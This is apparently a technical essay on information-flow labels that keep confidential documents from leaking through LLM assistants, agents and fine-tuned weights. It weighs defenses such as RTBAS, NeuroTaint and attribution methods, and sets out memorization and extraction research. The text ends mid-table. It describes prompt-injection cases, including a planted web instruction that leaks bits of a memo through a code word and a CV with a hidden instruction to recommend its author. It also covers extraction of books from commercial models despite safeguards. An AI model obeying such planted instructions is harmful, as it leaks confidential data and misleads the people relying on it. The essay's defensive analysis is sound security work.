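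- The memo gives another month. The draft says yes, which the handbook also supports. The label becomes {Ann, Ben, Carol}, the model writes "yes" again from the handbook, and the answer appears.

No text from the memo reaches Ben, but if he knows that Ann asked, he can infer from the silence that the merger probably closes in March. Fenton's program leaks its secret in a similar way, because whether a label changes there also depends on the secret.

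The system first computes a label L′ = s(x, C) and then an answer g(x, C_L′). The second step is like a search that filters first, so the noninterference proof for such a search covers it if L′ is fixed in advance. But the first step uses all of C, so two collections that look the same to Ben can lead to different labels.

The choice among the four labels in Ann's conversation can reveal at most 2 bits per answer, far less than a copied paragraph, but an attacker can choose which bits to collect. Someone who controls a web page that the assistant reads could add an instruction to reply with a strange code word if any document mentions Birch. The draft then contains the code word only if the memo names Birch, and whether an answer appears in the channel reveals whether it does. The attacker can repeat this for the other seven companies.

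The leak disappears if the system fixes the label before it reads anything confidential. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this option for cases where the destination is known in advance, but they suggest it to avoid the search, not to prevent the leak. If the answer is for the shared channel, the assistant retrieves only documents that all three employees may read. Another option is to write a separate answer for every audience, using only the documents that audience may read, so there is no choice to observe. This is close to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level. Three employees would need at most seven answers, but a large company would need far too many.

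The choice also does not matter while only Ann can see it, because she may read all three documents. She can look at the proposed label and decide whether to forward the answer. Her decision is a declassification, and she should know that it may reveal something about the memo.

The search is most useful when nobody knows yet where an answer will go, such as when a system saves answers for reuse or when people later forward an email. In these cases, the company also can't fix the label in advance.

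### RTBAS: hiding text before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that use tools. Before each step, a screener predicts which parts of the conversation the step needs. The system joins the labels of those parts, hides everything more restricted than the combined label, and then lets the model choose a tool. If the label doesn't allow the tool call, the system asks the user to confirm it.

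They built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant parts. The other uses attention, the weights that a transformer gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A small open model reads the conversation and the agent's output, and a small neural network learns to predict from that model's attention which parts of the conversation the output depended on. This network was right for 81% of new examples.

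Attention is a fairly weak sign that an output depends on an input. Zhong and colleagues scored attention from 0 to 1 for pairs of an input and a tool call. Of the scores for inputs that mattered, 14% were below 0.2 for agents that used GPT-4o, and 44% were for agents that used Claude. A simple cutoff at 0.2 would have dropped the labels of those inputs.

In RTBAS, such an error hides text the agent needed, but doesn't show the agent text too restricted for its label. In tests on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policies and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by less than 2%. In all but one of a separate set of tasks about accidental leaks, it ran the same tool calls without confirmation as a perfect screener would have.

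RTBAS needs one screening step, whereas the search for λ-similar labels may need many. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the search takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels. This is a worst case, because the search needs at most one test per level if the labels form a single ranking, such as public, secret and top secret.

The choice of label still leaks information, because the screener reads the whole conversation. The memo can affect whether the agent sends a message at once or waits for Ann's confirmation, and the recipient may notice the difference. RTBAS also replaces each hidden message with a marker, so the model can count how many are missing. It treats unlabeled text as public and trusted, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving it the most restrictive label.

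### Geometric Information Flow

The remaining methods estimate influence without regenerating the answer. *GIF* introduced one of them, Geometric Information Flow, in June 2026. A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. The method adds small random changes to the numbers for one span of the input, such as a sentence, and measures how much the probabilities of the next token change. If they hardly change, little information flows from that span to the output.

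The exact quantity is the mutual information between the random changes and the next token, which means the number of bits that the token reveals about the changes. This is too expensive to compute for a large model. The method therefore replaces the model with a simpler system that behaves almost identically for very small changes:

Y = AU + N

U is the random change, with variance τ in each direction, N is random noise with variance 1, and the matrix A describes how strongly the output probabilities respond. The mutual information of this simpler system is

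½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) = ½ Σ log(1 + τsᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and the numbers sᵢ are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. Each sᵢ gives the strength of the response in one independent direction. If τsᵢ is 15 in one direction, 3 in another and 0 in the rest, the span carries ½ × (log₂ 16 + log₂ 4) = 3 bits.

*GIF* illustrates this with an agent that screens job applicants. The company's instructions require five years of experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript experience, but his CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The method attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the company's instructions and 16 to everything else, so the recommendation came mainly from the applicant's text. The ranking is more informative than the numbers, because a single token from a vocabulary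 of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits, so 82 bits must either cover several tokens or be a large overestimate.

The benchmarks also used only the ranking. For each agent action, the method listed the 50 most influential input tokens, and the researchers counted how many of them the benchmark marks as malicious or private. The table gives the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, averaged over agents based on six models. Guessing would give 0.5.

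| Benchmark | What it tests | Geometric Information Flow | Attention, as in RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | Malicious instructions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDojo | Malicious instructions | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| AgentDAM | Leaks of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The method's weakest result is the one for private data, which matters most here. Attention also did better than the method in one case, scoring 0.94 against 0.80 on AgentDojo with the model Gemma 4. In another test, the method picked the three most influential spans, and a small model, Qwen 3 8B, used them to judge whether the agent had broken a rule. On the two benchmarks with malicious instructions, this combination matched GPT-5.5 reading the whole record, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

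The method can detect influence that a benchmark misses. In one run, an attacker told an agent to send the text of a particular email to the attacker's address. The agent sent different text there, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. Geometric Information Flow traced 31% of the information in the address to the attacker's instruction, while the attention method attributed the address mainly to harmless text.

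A computer-checked proof in Lean shows that the formula doesn't underestimate the true flow, apart from an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ goes to zero. The proof covers one prompt, one span and one position in the output, and it assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes. *GIF* notes that the proof doesn't verify any deployed model.

Confidential data needs a guarantee that covers large changes to the input. Ben wants to know whether the memo says "Birch" or the name of another company, and swapping one name for another is a much larger change than slightly adjusting the numbers for "Birch". The formula can also give a low score to a complete leak. For a choice between yes and no, the squared response of the output contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. If the memo mentions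 Birch and the model is almost certain to say so, small changes to the memo barely affect the answer, so the score is close to zero even though the answer reveals the secret.

### NeuroTaint: checking a finished run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for flows in the record of an agent's run after the run has finished. NeuroTaint keeps a graph of where each piece of data came from and saves the graph between sessions. If Ann's assistant stores a note about the merger on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, the graph still links the report to the memo.

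For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in what the agent sent. It checks for a unique marker it added to the source, for shared strings of text, and for passages with similar embeddings. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if neutral text had replaced the source. This check could catch the Birch notice, which copies nothing from the memo.

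Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks, and 200 of the scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, but it is designed to block any flow that might carry information, not to identify which ones did.

Ten of the 13 flows NeuroTaint missed involved text the agent had reworded repeatedly or stored and retrieved later. In the other three, the source changed what the agent did but left little trace in the text. Most false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the source, or from facts the model had already learned. A company would face both problems with real documents, because a memo about a merger and a public article about the same merger have similar embeddings.

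The result also depends on the agent's model. With Claude Opus 4.6 in place of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often refused to pass the data on, which left fewer flows to find. Their labels record what each scenario was meant to cause, whether or not it happened in a given run, so the test can't fully separate refusals from missed leaks.

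### A taxonomy of flows through model calls

Programs often build a prompt by inserting values into a template, for example a customer's message after "Summarize this complaint:". *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies what happens to each inserted value. The 25 labels in its taxonomy, PRISM, are descriptions, not access rules. Some describe how much of the value is kept, from copying it word for word, to rewording or summarizing it, to reducing it to a yes or no, to ignoring it. Others describe the form of the output, such as program code. If all the labels for a value indicate that it didn't reach the output, an analysis can drop that value.

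Three language models annotated 8,119 pairs of a value and an output from real programs, and Xu and colleagues kept the annotations on which at least two models agreed. Only 7% of the values had no visible effect on the output. Dropping the labels of unused inputs would therefore gain little in such programs, presumably because developers seldom put a value in a prompt for no reason. A context full of search results probably contains more text that the model doesn't use.

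They then tested whether the labels help find attacks in which a value reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command. Reviewers examined 353 pairs of a value and an operation and found a possible flow in 110. Flagging every pair finds all 110, with 243 false alarms. The reported rates imply that PRISM, combined with a language model that reads the surrounding code, found 103, with 39 false alarms. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed flows and false alarms, rose from 47.5% to 81.7%. The paper's error analysis counts 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, which doesn't match these rates.

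Xu and colleagues state that the method is sound only if the labels are right. The reviewers found that 4 of the 30 pairs whose value was labeled "ignored" could still carry an attack. A model may ignore a value in one run and use a different value in the next, and a label that describes one run can't rule this out. Run-time monitors have the same weakness with implicit flows.

The taxonomy would also need a change before a company could use it for confidential data, because it counts a refusal as a sign that the value didn't reach the output. If the assistant answers Ben's question about layoffs with "I can't discuss the merger", Ben learns from the refusal that there is a merger.

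### What a mistake costs

The five methods fail in different ways when they wrongly decide that an input had no influence:

| Method | How it judges influence | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Tests how well the model predicts its draft without the input | The new answer lacks the information |
| Zhong and colleagues | Asks a second model or uses attention | The agent acts without the information |
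| *GIF* | Makes small changes to the input | A secret may go out with too permissive a label |
| Cai and colleagues | Compares texts, then asks a model what would have happened | The audit misses a leak |
| Xu and colleagues | Sorts inputs by what the output shows of them | The analysis misses a flow |

Only the first two methods limit what the text of an answer can contain. They do this by removing documents, so the limit does not depend on how accurately they estimate influence. A system could therefore use any of the other methods to choose which documents to remove, as long as the model then rewrites the answer without them. A poor estimate would make the answer less useful, but the removed documents could affect it only through the choice of label.

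## Fine-tuning: what label the weights should carry

An assistant can rewrite an answer without the merger memo because the memo is a separate text in its context. Once the company has fine-tuned a model on the memo, nobody can simply remove it, so the weights need their own label.

### Two weights and two documents

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Each step measures the error in the model's predictions and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show what this does to labels. It predicts a number from two inputs:

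prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the payroll file supplies one training example, with the input (1, 0) and the correct answer p. The merger memo supplies another, with the input (1, 1) and the correct answer m. The squared loss, halved to keep the formulas short, is

L = ½(w₁ − p)² + ½(w₁ + w₂ − m)²

Each training step subtracts from each weight the slope of the loss in that weight, multiplied by a step size η:

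w₁ ← w₁ − η[(w₁ − p) + (w₁ + w₂ − m)]

w₂ ← w₂ − η(w₁ + w₂ − m)

The payroll answer p does not appear in the second line, because the payroll example has a zero as its second input. It therefore looks as if w₂ could keep the memo's label, {Ann, Carol}. Here is what happens when both weights start at zero and η is 0.1:

| | w₁ | w₂ | Who may read w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.1p + 0.1m | 0.1m | Ann, Carol |
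| After two steps | 0.18p + 0.17m | 0.18m − 0.01p | Ann |
| After very many steps | p | m − p | Ann |

After one step, w₂ depends only on the memo. The second step computes the memo's error using w₁, which the payroll file has already changed, so p reaches w₂ through w₁. By the end of training, w₂ depends equally on the two documents.

The last row also shows that a taint tracker can be too strict. It marks w₁ with both documents at the first step and never removes the mark, even though the memo's effect on w₁ shrinks toward zero. Solving two equations is enough to show this here, but nobody can do the same for a language model with billions of weights.

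In a language model, almost every weight contributes to each prediction, and training then uses the prediction's error to adjust almost every weight. A tracker that followed this arithmetic would soon add every training document to the label of every weight that training changes. Some fine-tuning methods freeze the original model and train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The original weights then keep their old label, but information from the documents still mixes inside the adapter.

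### The label of a fine-tuned model

Since individual labels don't stay distinct, the weights θ as a whole get the join of the labels of all the documents d₁ to dₙ used in training:

ℓ(θ) = ℓ(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(dₙ)

Every answer is computed from the weights and the context, so its label is

ℓ(answer) = ℓ(θ) ⊔ ℓ(context)

A model fine-tuned on the handbook, the payroll file and the merger memo has the label {Ann}. Ben and Carol may not use it, even to ask about the holiday rules. Ann may use it, but she can't forward its answers without declassifying them. Starting a new conversation resets the label of the context but not the label of the weights.

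If someone then adds a file that only Ben may read, the label becomes {Ann} ∩ {Ben}, which is empty, so nobody may use the model. Wutschitz and colleagues likewise say that only users with access to the whole dataset, if there are any, can safely use a model fine-tuned on it, and that giving anyone else access is a declassification.

Often no user will be allowed to read every training file. Suppose each employee can read 99% of a company's files, and the files they can't read are scattered at random. The chance that a given employee can read all of 1,000 training files is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000. Real permissions are less random, and a few executives or administrators may have access to everything, but a company seldom fine-tunes a model just for them.

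The simplest remedy is to train only on files that all the intended users may read. Another is to train a separate model for each access policy, but Tiwari and colleagues note that this takes up to 2ᵐ models for m security domains, or 1,024 models for ten domains. Training a separate part of one model on each domain needs only ten parts for the same ten domains.

The weights' label must also reflect later changes in permissions. If Ann loses access to the payroll file, the model loses its only reader. The company therefore has to keep the list of training files with the model and recompute the join whenever one of their labels changes. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that if a change requires expensive retraining, operators may delay the retraining, and users who have lost access to a document could still learn its contents through the model.

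### Documents that affect training without being in the training set

A confidential document can influence a model that never trains on it, through any of several decisions made before or during training. This is an implicit flow, like the one from the merger memo to the word stored in `notice`.

**Choice of data.** Suppose the company builds a model for all staff from the handbook and public news. To make the model more useful, a program selects the news articles that most resemble the company's files. Those files include the merger memo, so the program selects dozens of articles about Birch. Every text in the training set is harmless, but Ben may notice that the model knows far more about Birch than about any similar company.

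**Stopping point.** Developers often stop training when the error on an evaluation set stops falling. Suppose the small model trains only on the payroll example, but the evaluation set contains the memo. After k steps, the first weight is

w₁ = p(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

Ben is allowed to read the payroll file, so he knows p and can work out k, the number of steps, from w₁. Because k depended on the memo, he learns something about the memo from a model that was never trained on it.

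**Hyperparameters** are settings that developers choose, such as the step size η. If developers try five step sizes and keep the one that works best on confidential files, the choice depends on those files.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and it usually builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that appear often in a sample of text. If many documents in the sample contain a secret project's code name, the name may get its own token. Ben could then find it by reading the vocabulary, which is normally a plain list stored with the model. Fine-tuning usually keeps the original model's tokenizer, so this problem arises mainly when a company extends the vocabulary or trains a model from scratch.

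These flows differ greatly in size. A choice among n options reveals at most log₂ n bits, so picking one of eight saved checkpoints reveals at most 3 bits, and picking one of five step sizes at most about 2.3. But a program that keeps or rejects each of 10,000 articles has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible selections, so its choice could reveal up to 10,000 bits.

Denning's remedy for branches in a program applies here. The weights' label has to include the labels of everything that helped decide how training went, including the evaluation files. If the company wants a model that everyone may use, it should make these decisions using only documents that everyone may read.

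### Merged, compressed and further-trained models

Developers often make new models from old ones, and the new weights are again computed from labeled data. Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. If one model was trained on the payroll file and the other on the memo, the merged model has the label {Ann}.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The quantized model has the same label as the original. Rounding destroys some information, but a model with seven billion weights at 4 bits each still takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which is enough space to hold many payroll files.

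Further training adds the labels of the new data and removes none of the old ones. Later training on harmless text can't be relied on to remove what a model learned from confidential data, as the small model shows. After long training, its weights are p and m − p. Suppose the company then trains it on a handbook example with the input (1, 0) and the correct answer h. The first weight moves from p to h. The second weight doesn't change, because its input is zero, so anyone who gives the model the input (0, 1) still gets m − p. A language model could keep what it learned from the memo in a similar way while it trains on unrelated text.

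The same rule covers the by-products of training. Checkpoints and adapters carry the label of the data used up to that point. To save space, some developers distribute only the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the public original. This difference carries the same label, because it contains everything the company's documents added to the model.

### Holding the weights and querying the model

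Ben can do more with a copy of the weights than if he can only send questions to a server and read the answers. He can compute the exact probability the model gives to any sentence, so he can compare "The company will buy Birch" with the same sentence about each of the other seven companies. He can compare the weights with those of the public original, and he can retrain the model so that it stops refusing questions. He can do all this as often as he likes without leaving a record on the company's server.

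It is tempting to conclude that queries can have a less restrictive label than the weights. But an answer is computed from the weights, so by default it has at least their label, and the small model shows how little a restriction on queries may achieve. Suppose p is 4 and m is 6, training stops after two steps, and the server lets Ben use only the input (1, 0), which comes from a file he may read. The server returns

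w₁ = 0.18 × 4 + 0.17 × 6 = 1.74

Ben knows p. If he also knows the step size and the number of steps, he can use the answer to one permitted question to calculate the exact number in the memo: (1.74 − 0.72) / 0.17 = 6.

A lower label for queries therefore needs an argument that covers everything Ben could learn from all his questions together. The argument can be based on a limit on the form and number of answers. If the server gives Ben at most 1,000 yes-or-no answers, he can learn at most 1,000 bits, although that is more than enough for the name of a company and a closing date. The argument can also be based on a proof about the training method, such as one that uses differential privacy. An instruction not to discuss the merger does not limit the total Ben can learn, and neither does a filter that looks for the word "Birch".

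Any argument about queries also fails if someone copies the weights from the server. Wutschitz and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model and its parameters, which is the safer assumption for a model that a company may later move, sell or lose.

### Can attribution narrow the label?

Training-data attribution tries to identify the training documents responsible for a particular output. If it could show that neither the payroll file nor the memo influenced Ann's note about the holiday rules, the note could go to everyone.

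One approach uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics for machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimate how an output would change if the developers trained the model again without one document. Let q be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of Ann's note, and let L_d be the loss on document d. The estimated change in q is

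Δq ≈ ∇q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_d(θ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The term ∇L_d(θ) measures how the document's loss changes with each weight. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would move if the document were removed, taking the other documents into account. Multiplying that estimate by the gradient of q gives the resulting change in the output.

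For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They also needed a gradient for every training text they considered. In one method, they saved computation by first narrowing the candidates by matching words.

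Researchers check such estimates by retraining models without some of the data and comparing the real changes with the predicted ones. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom write that earlier methods' estimates for large models often correlate only weakly with the real changes. Their method achieves close to the best possible accuracy, but it has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains. That may be practical for a few disputed answers, but not for every answer an assistant gives.

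Text matching takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open models, searches trillions of tokens of training data within seconds to find long passages of an output that appear there word for word. Its developers caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

Neither approach can prove that a document had no effect. With p = 4 and m = 6, the small model's output for the input (0, 1) is m − p = 2. Text matching would miss the documents' effect here, because the number comes entirely from the two documents but appears in neither. Similarly, advice to take a short lease can depend on the memo without repeating any of its words.

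Influence functions also fail on this model. After long training, the model predicts both examples perfectly, so the error on each is zero and so is ∇L_d. The formula therefore gives both documents zero influence on every output. But if the company retrained the model from the start without the memo, w₂ would stay at zero, and the prediction for (1, 1) would be 4 instead of 6. The formula does not capture this because the old weights still fit the remaining example perfectly, so further training on that example would not change them. A language model that has memorized a text also predicts it almost perfectly, so the estimate may be low for the document that most needs protection.

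Even perfect scores for single documents would not be enough to choose the label. If the payroll file and the memo both give the merger's closing date, a model retrained without one of them might still output the date. Each document would therefore seem unnecessary, and a label based on these scores would wrongly drop both.

Wutschitz and colleagues avoid this by defining a source as any set of documents that would produce the same distribution of answers as the full collection. To show that the handbook alone is a source of the staff note, the company would have to train a second model on the handbook and compare the two. It could then let the staff use the second model instead.

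Attribution can still give a person useful evidence. Wutschitz and colleagues describe someone about to send an email written with an assistant's help. The sender can look at the likely sources, see that the recipient isn't allowed to read one of them, and decide whether to declassify the text. A list of sources helps most when it reveals a problem, because an empty list doesn't show that there is none.

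### How regulators and courts answer

European privacy regulators have considered a closely related question, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The answer matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. Ireland's regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the law across Europe. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that such a model is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters even if the developers never meant the model to reveal it, so regulators have to judge each model separately.

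A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone will extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost and available technology. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make queries safer without making direct extraction any harder. It also accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use.

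This resembles a restrictive default label that the developer can lower by presenting evidence. Tests provide limited evidence, since resisting well-known attacks doesn't show that a model resists others. The standard is still looser than noninterference, which allows the data no effect at all. It also protects only information about people, so it covers the payroll file but mostly not a memo about two companies. A model designed to answer questions about particular employees' pay from its training data could never count as anonymous.

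In November 2025, two courts hearing copyright cases gave opposite answers on whether a model's weights contain a copy of its training data. The first case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained on photographs belonging to Getty Images. On November 4, the High Court in London ruled that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy". According to Wiggin (2025), Getty accepted that the weights did not store its pictures, but argued that making them had involved copying. The judge held that an article that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing one, and described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features. This point decided the claim. According to Paul, Weiss, she had also found that offering the weights for download in the UK, where people did download them, amounted to importing them.

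In the second case, GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court ruled that a model reproduces lyrics both when it memorizes them and when it delivers them to a user, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. Very simple questions, such as asking for the chorus of a named song, had been enough to get the lyrics, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA did not have to point to particular data inside the model. CMS adds that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The court said that the details of how memorization works could remain open, in a passage translated by Taylor Wessing (2025).

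Neither ruling has settled the matter. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) quotes a High Court judge as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI also appealed, and its appeal is likely to focus on memorization, according to Preiss and Hersey's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (2025). That appeal was still open on July 31, 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the Munich court had also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a music-generation company, in a decision that was not yet final. The court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work without preserving every detail, according to The Freelance's *German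 court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

The two November rulings rest partly on different facts. In London, both sides accepted that the weights stored no copy, whereas in Munich the model reproduced the lyrics when asked. Weights can reveal a document without containing a copy of it, as m − p does, so their confidentiality label doesn't depend on which court was right about copies. The London judge accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, and under Denning's rule that alone means the weights inherit the photographs' label.

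## What can be recovered from trained models

By the join rule, only Ann may use a model fine-tuned on the handbook, the payroll file and the merger memo. This would be needlessly strict if the model could never reveal anything about the two confidential documents. Researchers have measured how much training text they can extract from models, and their results can help a company decide whether a less restrictive label would be safe.

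### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. A model can memorize text that no known prompt brings out, so extraction finds only part of what it has memorized. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to work out whether the model trained on it. Suppose Ben finds a page on the office printer announcing the purchase of Birch, which could be a real draft or a colleague's joke. If he can tell that the company's model trained on it, he knows the page came from the company's files.

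Membership inference is the attack closest to the definition of noninterference, which requires Ben's answers to have the same probabilities with and without the memo. If Ben can tell the two cases apart more reliably than by guessing, the probabilities must differ. A model can therefore violate noninterference even if nobody can extract a sentence of the memo from it.

The standard extraction test, which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extracting books from production language models*, uses a 100-token passage from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, and the extraction succeeds only if the next 50 tokens the model writes match the original exactly. A match of that length, about 37 words, is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

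In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages, some rare and sensitive, from a language model. They later showed that extraction increases with model size and the number of times a text appears in the training data, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. Longer prompts also made extraction more likely.

Models memorize some rare passages as well as repeated ones, so a memo may not be safe just because it appears in the training data only once. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with others that occurred at most five times. Training on other text kept weakening the model's memorization of the frequent passages, so the model retained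 them only through repetition. It hardly affected the rare ones. The study covered only 32 passages of each kind, but the result is consistent with the concern that a model can retain an unusual document after training on it very few times.

### How likely a model is to reproduce a text

The standard test gives only a yes or a no. A more informative measure is the probability that the model continues a prompt x with the exact tokens y₁ to yₜ:

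p = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Someone who has the weights can compute this directly. Someone who can only send queries has to keep asking until the text appears. The number of attempts needed to see it at least once with probability q is

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most probable continuation differs slightly from the book, so extraction fails under the standard test. But the model writes the exact text with probability 0.143, so 20 attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Three continuations that are identical or nearly identical to the book have a combined probability of 0.36.

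Counting near-identical text as well as exact matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 0.85. A company that tests only for exact matches will miss leaks that matter, because a payroll entry with a misplaced comma reveals as much as the original.

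Exact matching is also fragile. Eichin and colleagues sampled passages from a published list of those the Pythia models had memorized, and couldn't reproduce the result for 10% to 20% of them. They suspect the cause is tiny numerical differences between computers, which can change which token is most probable.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

Reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it. If Ben types a sentence from the memo and asks the assistant to repeat it, the assistant will do so whether or not it was trained on the memo. A capable model may also complete a common phrase correctly without having seen the document.

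Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, which appeared in July, deal with this by running the same test on text that the model can't have memorized:

1. The tester collects the candidates, which are texts that the model trained on or may have trained on.
2. The tester collects N controls. These match the candidates in source, format and length, but the model has never seen them, for example because someone wrote them after training ended.
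3. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α and a way of scoring texts, such as the probability p above, and scores all the texts in the same way.
4. For each candidate s, the tester computes a p-value:

   p-value(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

5. The tester concludes that the model memorized s only if the p-value is at most α.

If the model had never seen s, the score of s would be another draw from the scores of unseen texts, so it would be equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. The chance of a p-value of α or less would therefore be at most α.

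Suppose Ann tests the merger memo against 99 memos that the company wrote after it trained the model. If the merger memo scores higher than all of them, its p-value is 1/100, the lowest possible with 99 controls. If four controls score at least as high, the p-value is 5/100. Ann also has to make sure that none of the later memos quotes the merger memo, since the model would then have been trained on part of a control.

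The test suits researchers who want to avoid false claims of memorization. Ben can use much weaker evidence. He has eight sentences, one for each company the memo might name. He can compare each with only the other seven, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, which no researcher would accept. But if the model usually gives the true name the highest probability, Ben will usually bet on the right company.

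### A quarter of the short matches

Cooper and colleagues ran this comparison on OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue with the next 10 or the next 50. The false-positive floor in the table is the rate at which the test flags passages that the model never saw:

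| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

With 10 tokens, testing only training passages would suggest that the model had memorized 7.54% of them. But 1.84% of unseen passages pass the same test, so about 24% of these apparent extractions (1.84 / 7.54) are not evidence of memorization, though the comparison can't identify which ones. With 50 tokens, only one supposedly unseen passage passed, and it turned out to have been in the training data. This result supports the traditional length of 50 tokens.

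Short continuations produce more matches, but the matches are weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues scored passages by probability and set a threshold that allowed about one false positive in 1,000. After subtracting false positives, 2.64% of training passages were above the threshold for 50-token continuations and 1.06% for 10-token continuations. Both figures would be close to zero if training on these passages had left no trace in the model.

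### Thresholds for books

For a single document, Cooper and colleagues used one matched document as the control. They took four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data and paired each with a newer book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then computed the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. The threshold for each pair is the highest probability of any passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works.

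These thresholds, which range from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, are so low because the probability of a passage is the product of 50 token probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.38, which is quite high for new prose, the passage has a probability of 0.38⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore strong evidence of memorization, although it is very unlikely ever to be seen in the model's output. At a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a thousand attempts per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage once.

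By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues propose to call text "extractable" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and can be extracted within a realistic number of attempts.

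The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% is a reason to treat a copy of the weights as more dangerous than query access, since someone with the weights doesn't have to wait for an improbable passage to appear.

### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards that are meant to stop them from reproducing protected text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could extract books from four such models anyway. They measured the share of a book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best results were:

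| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
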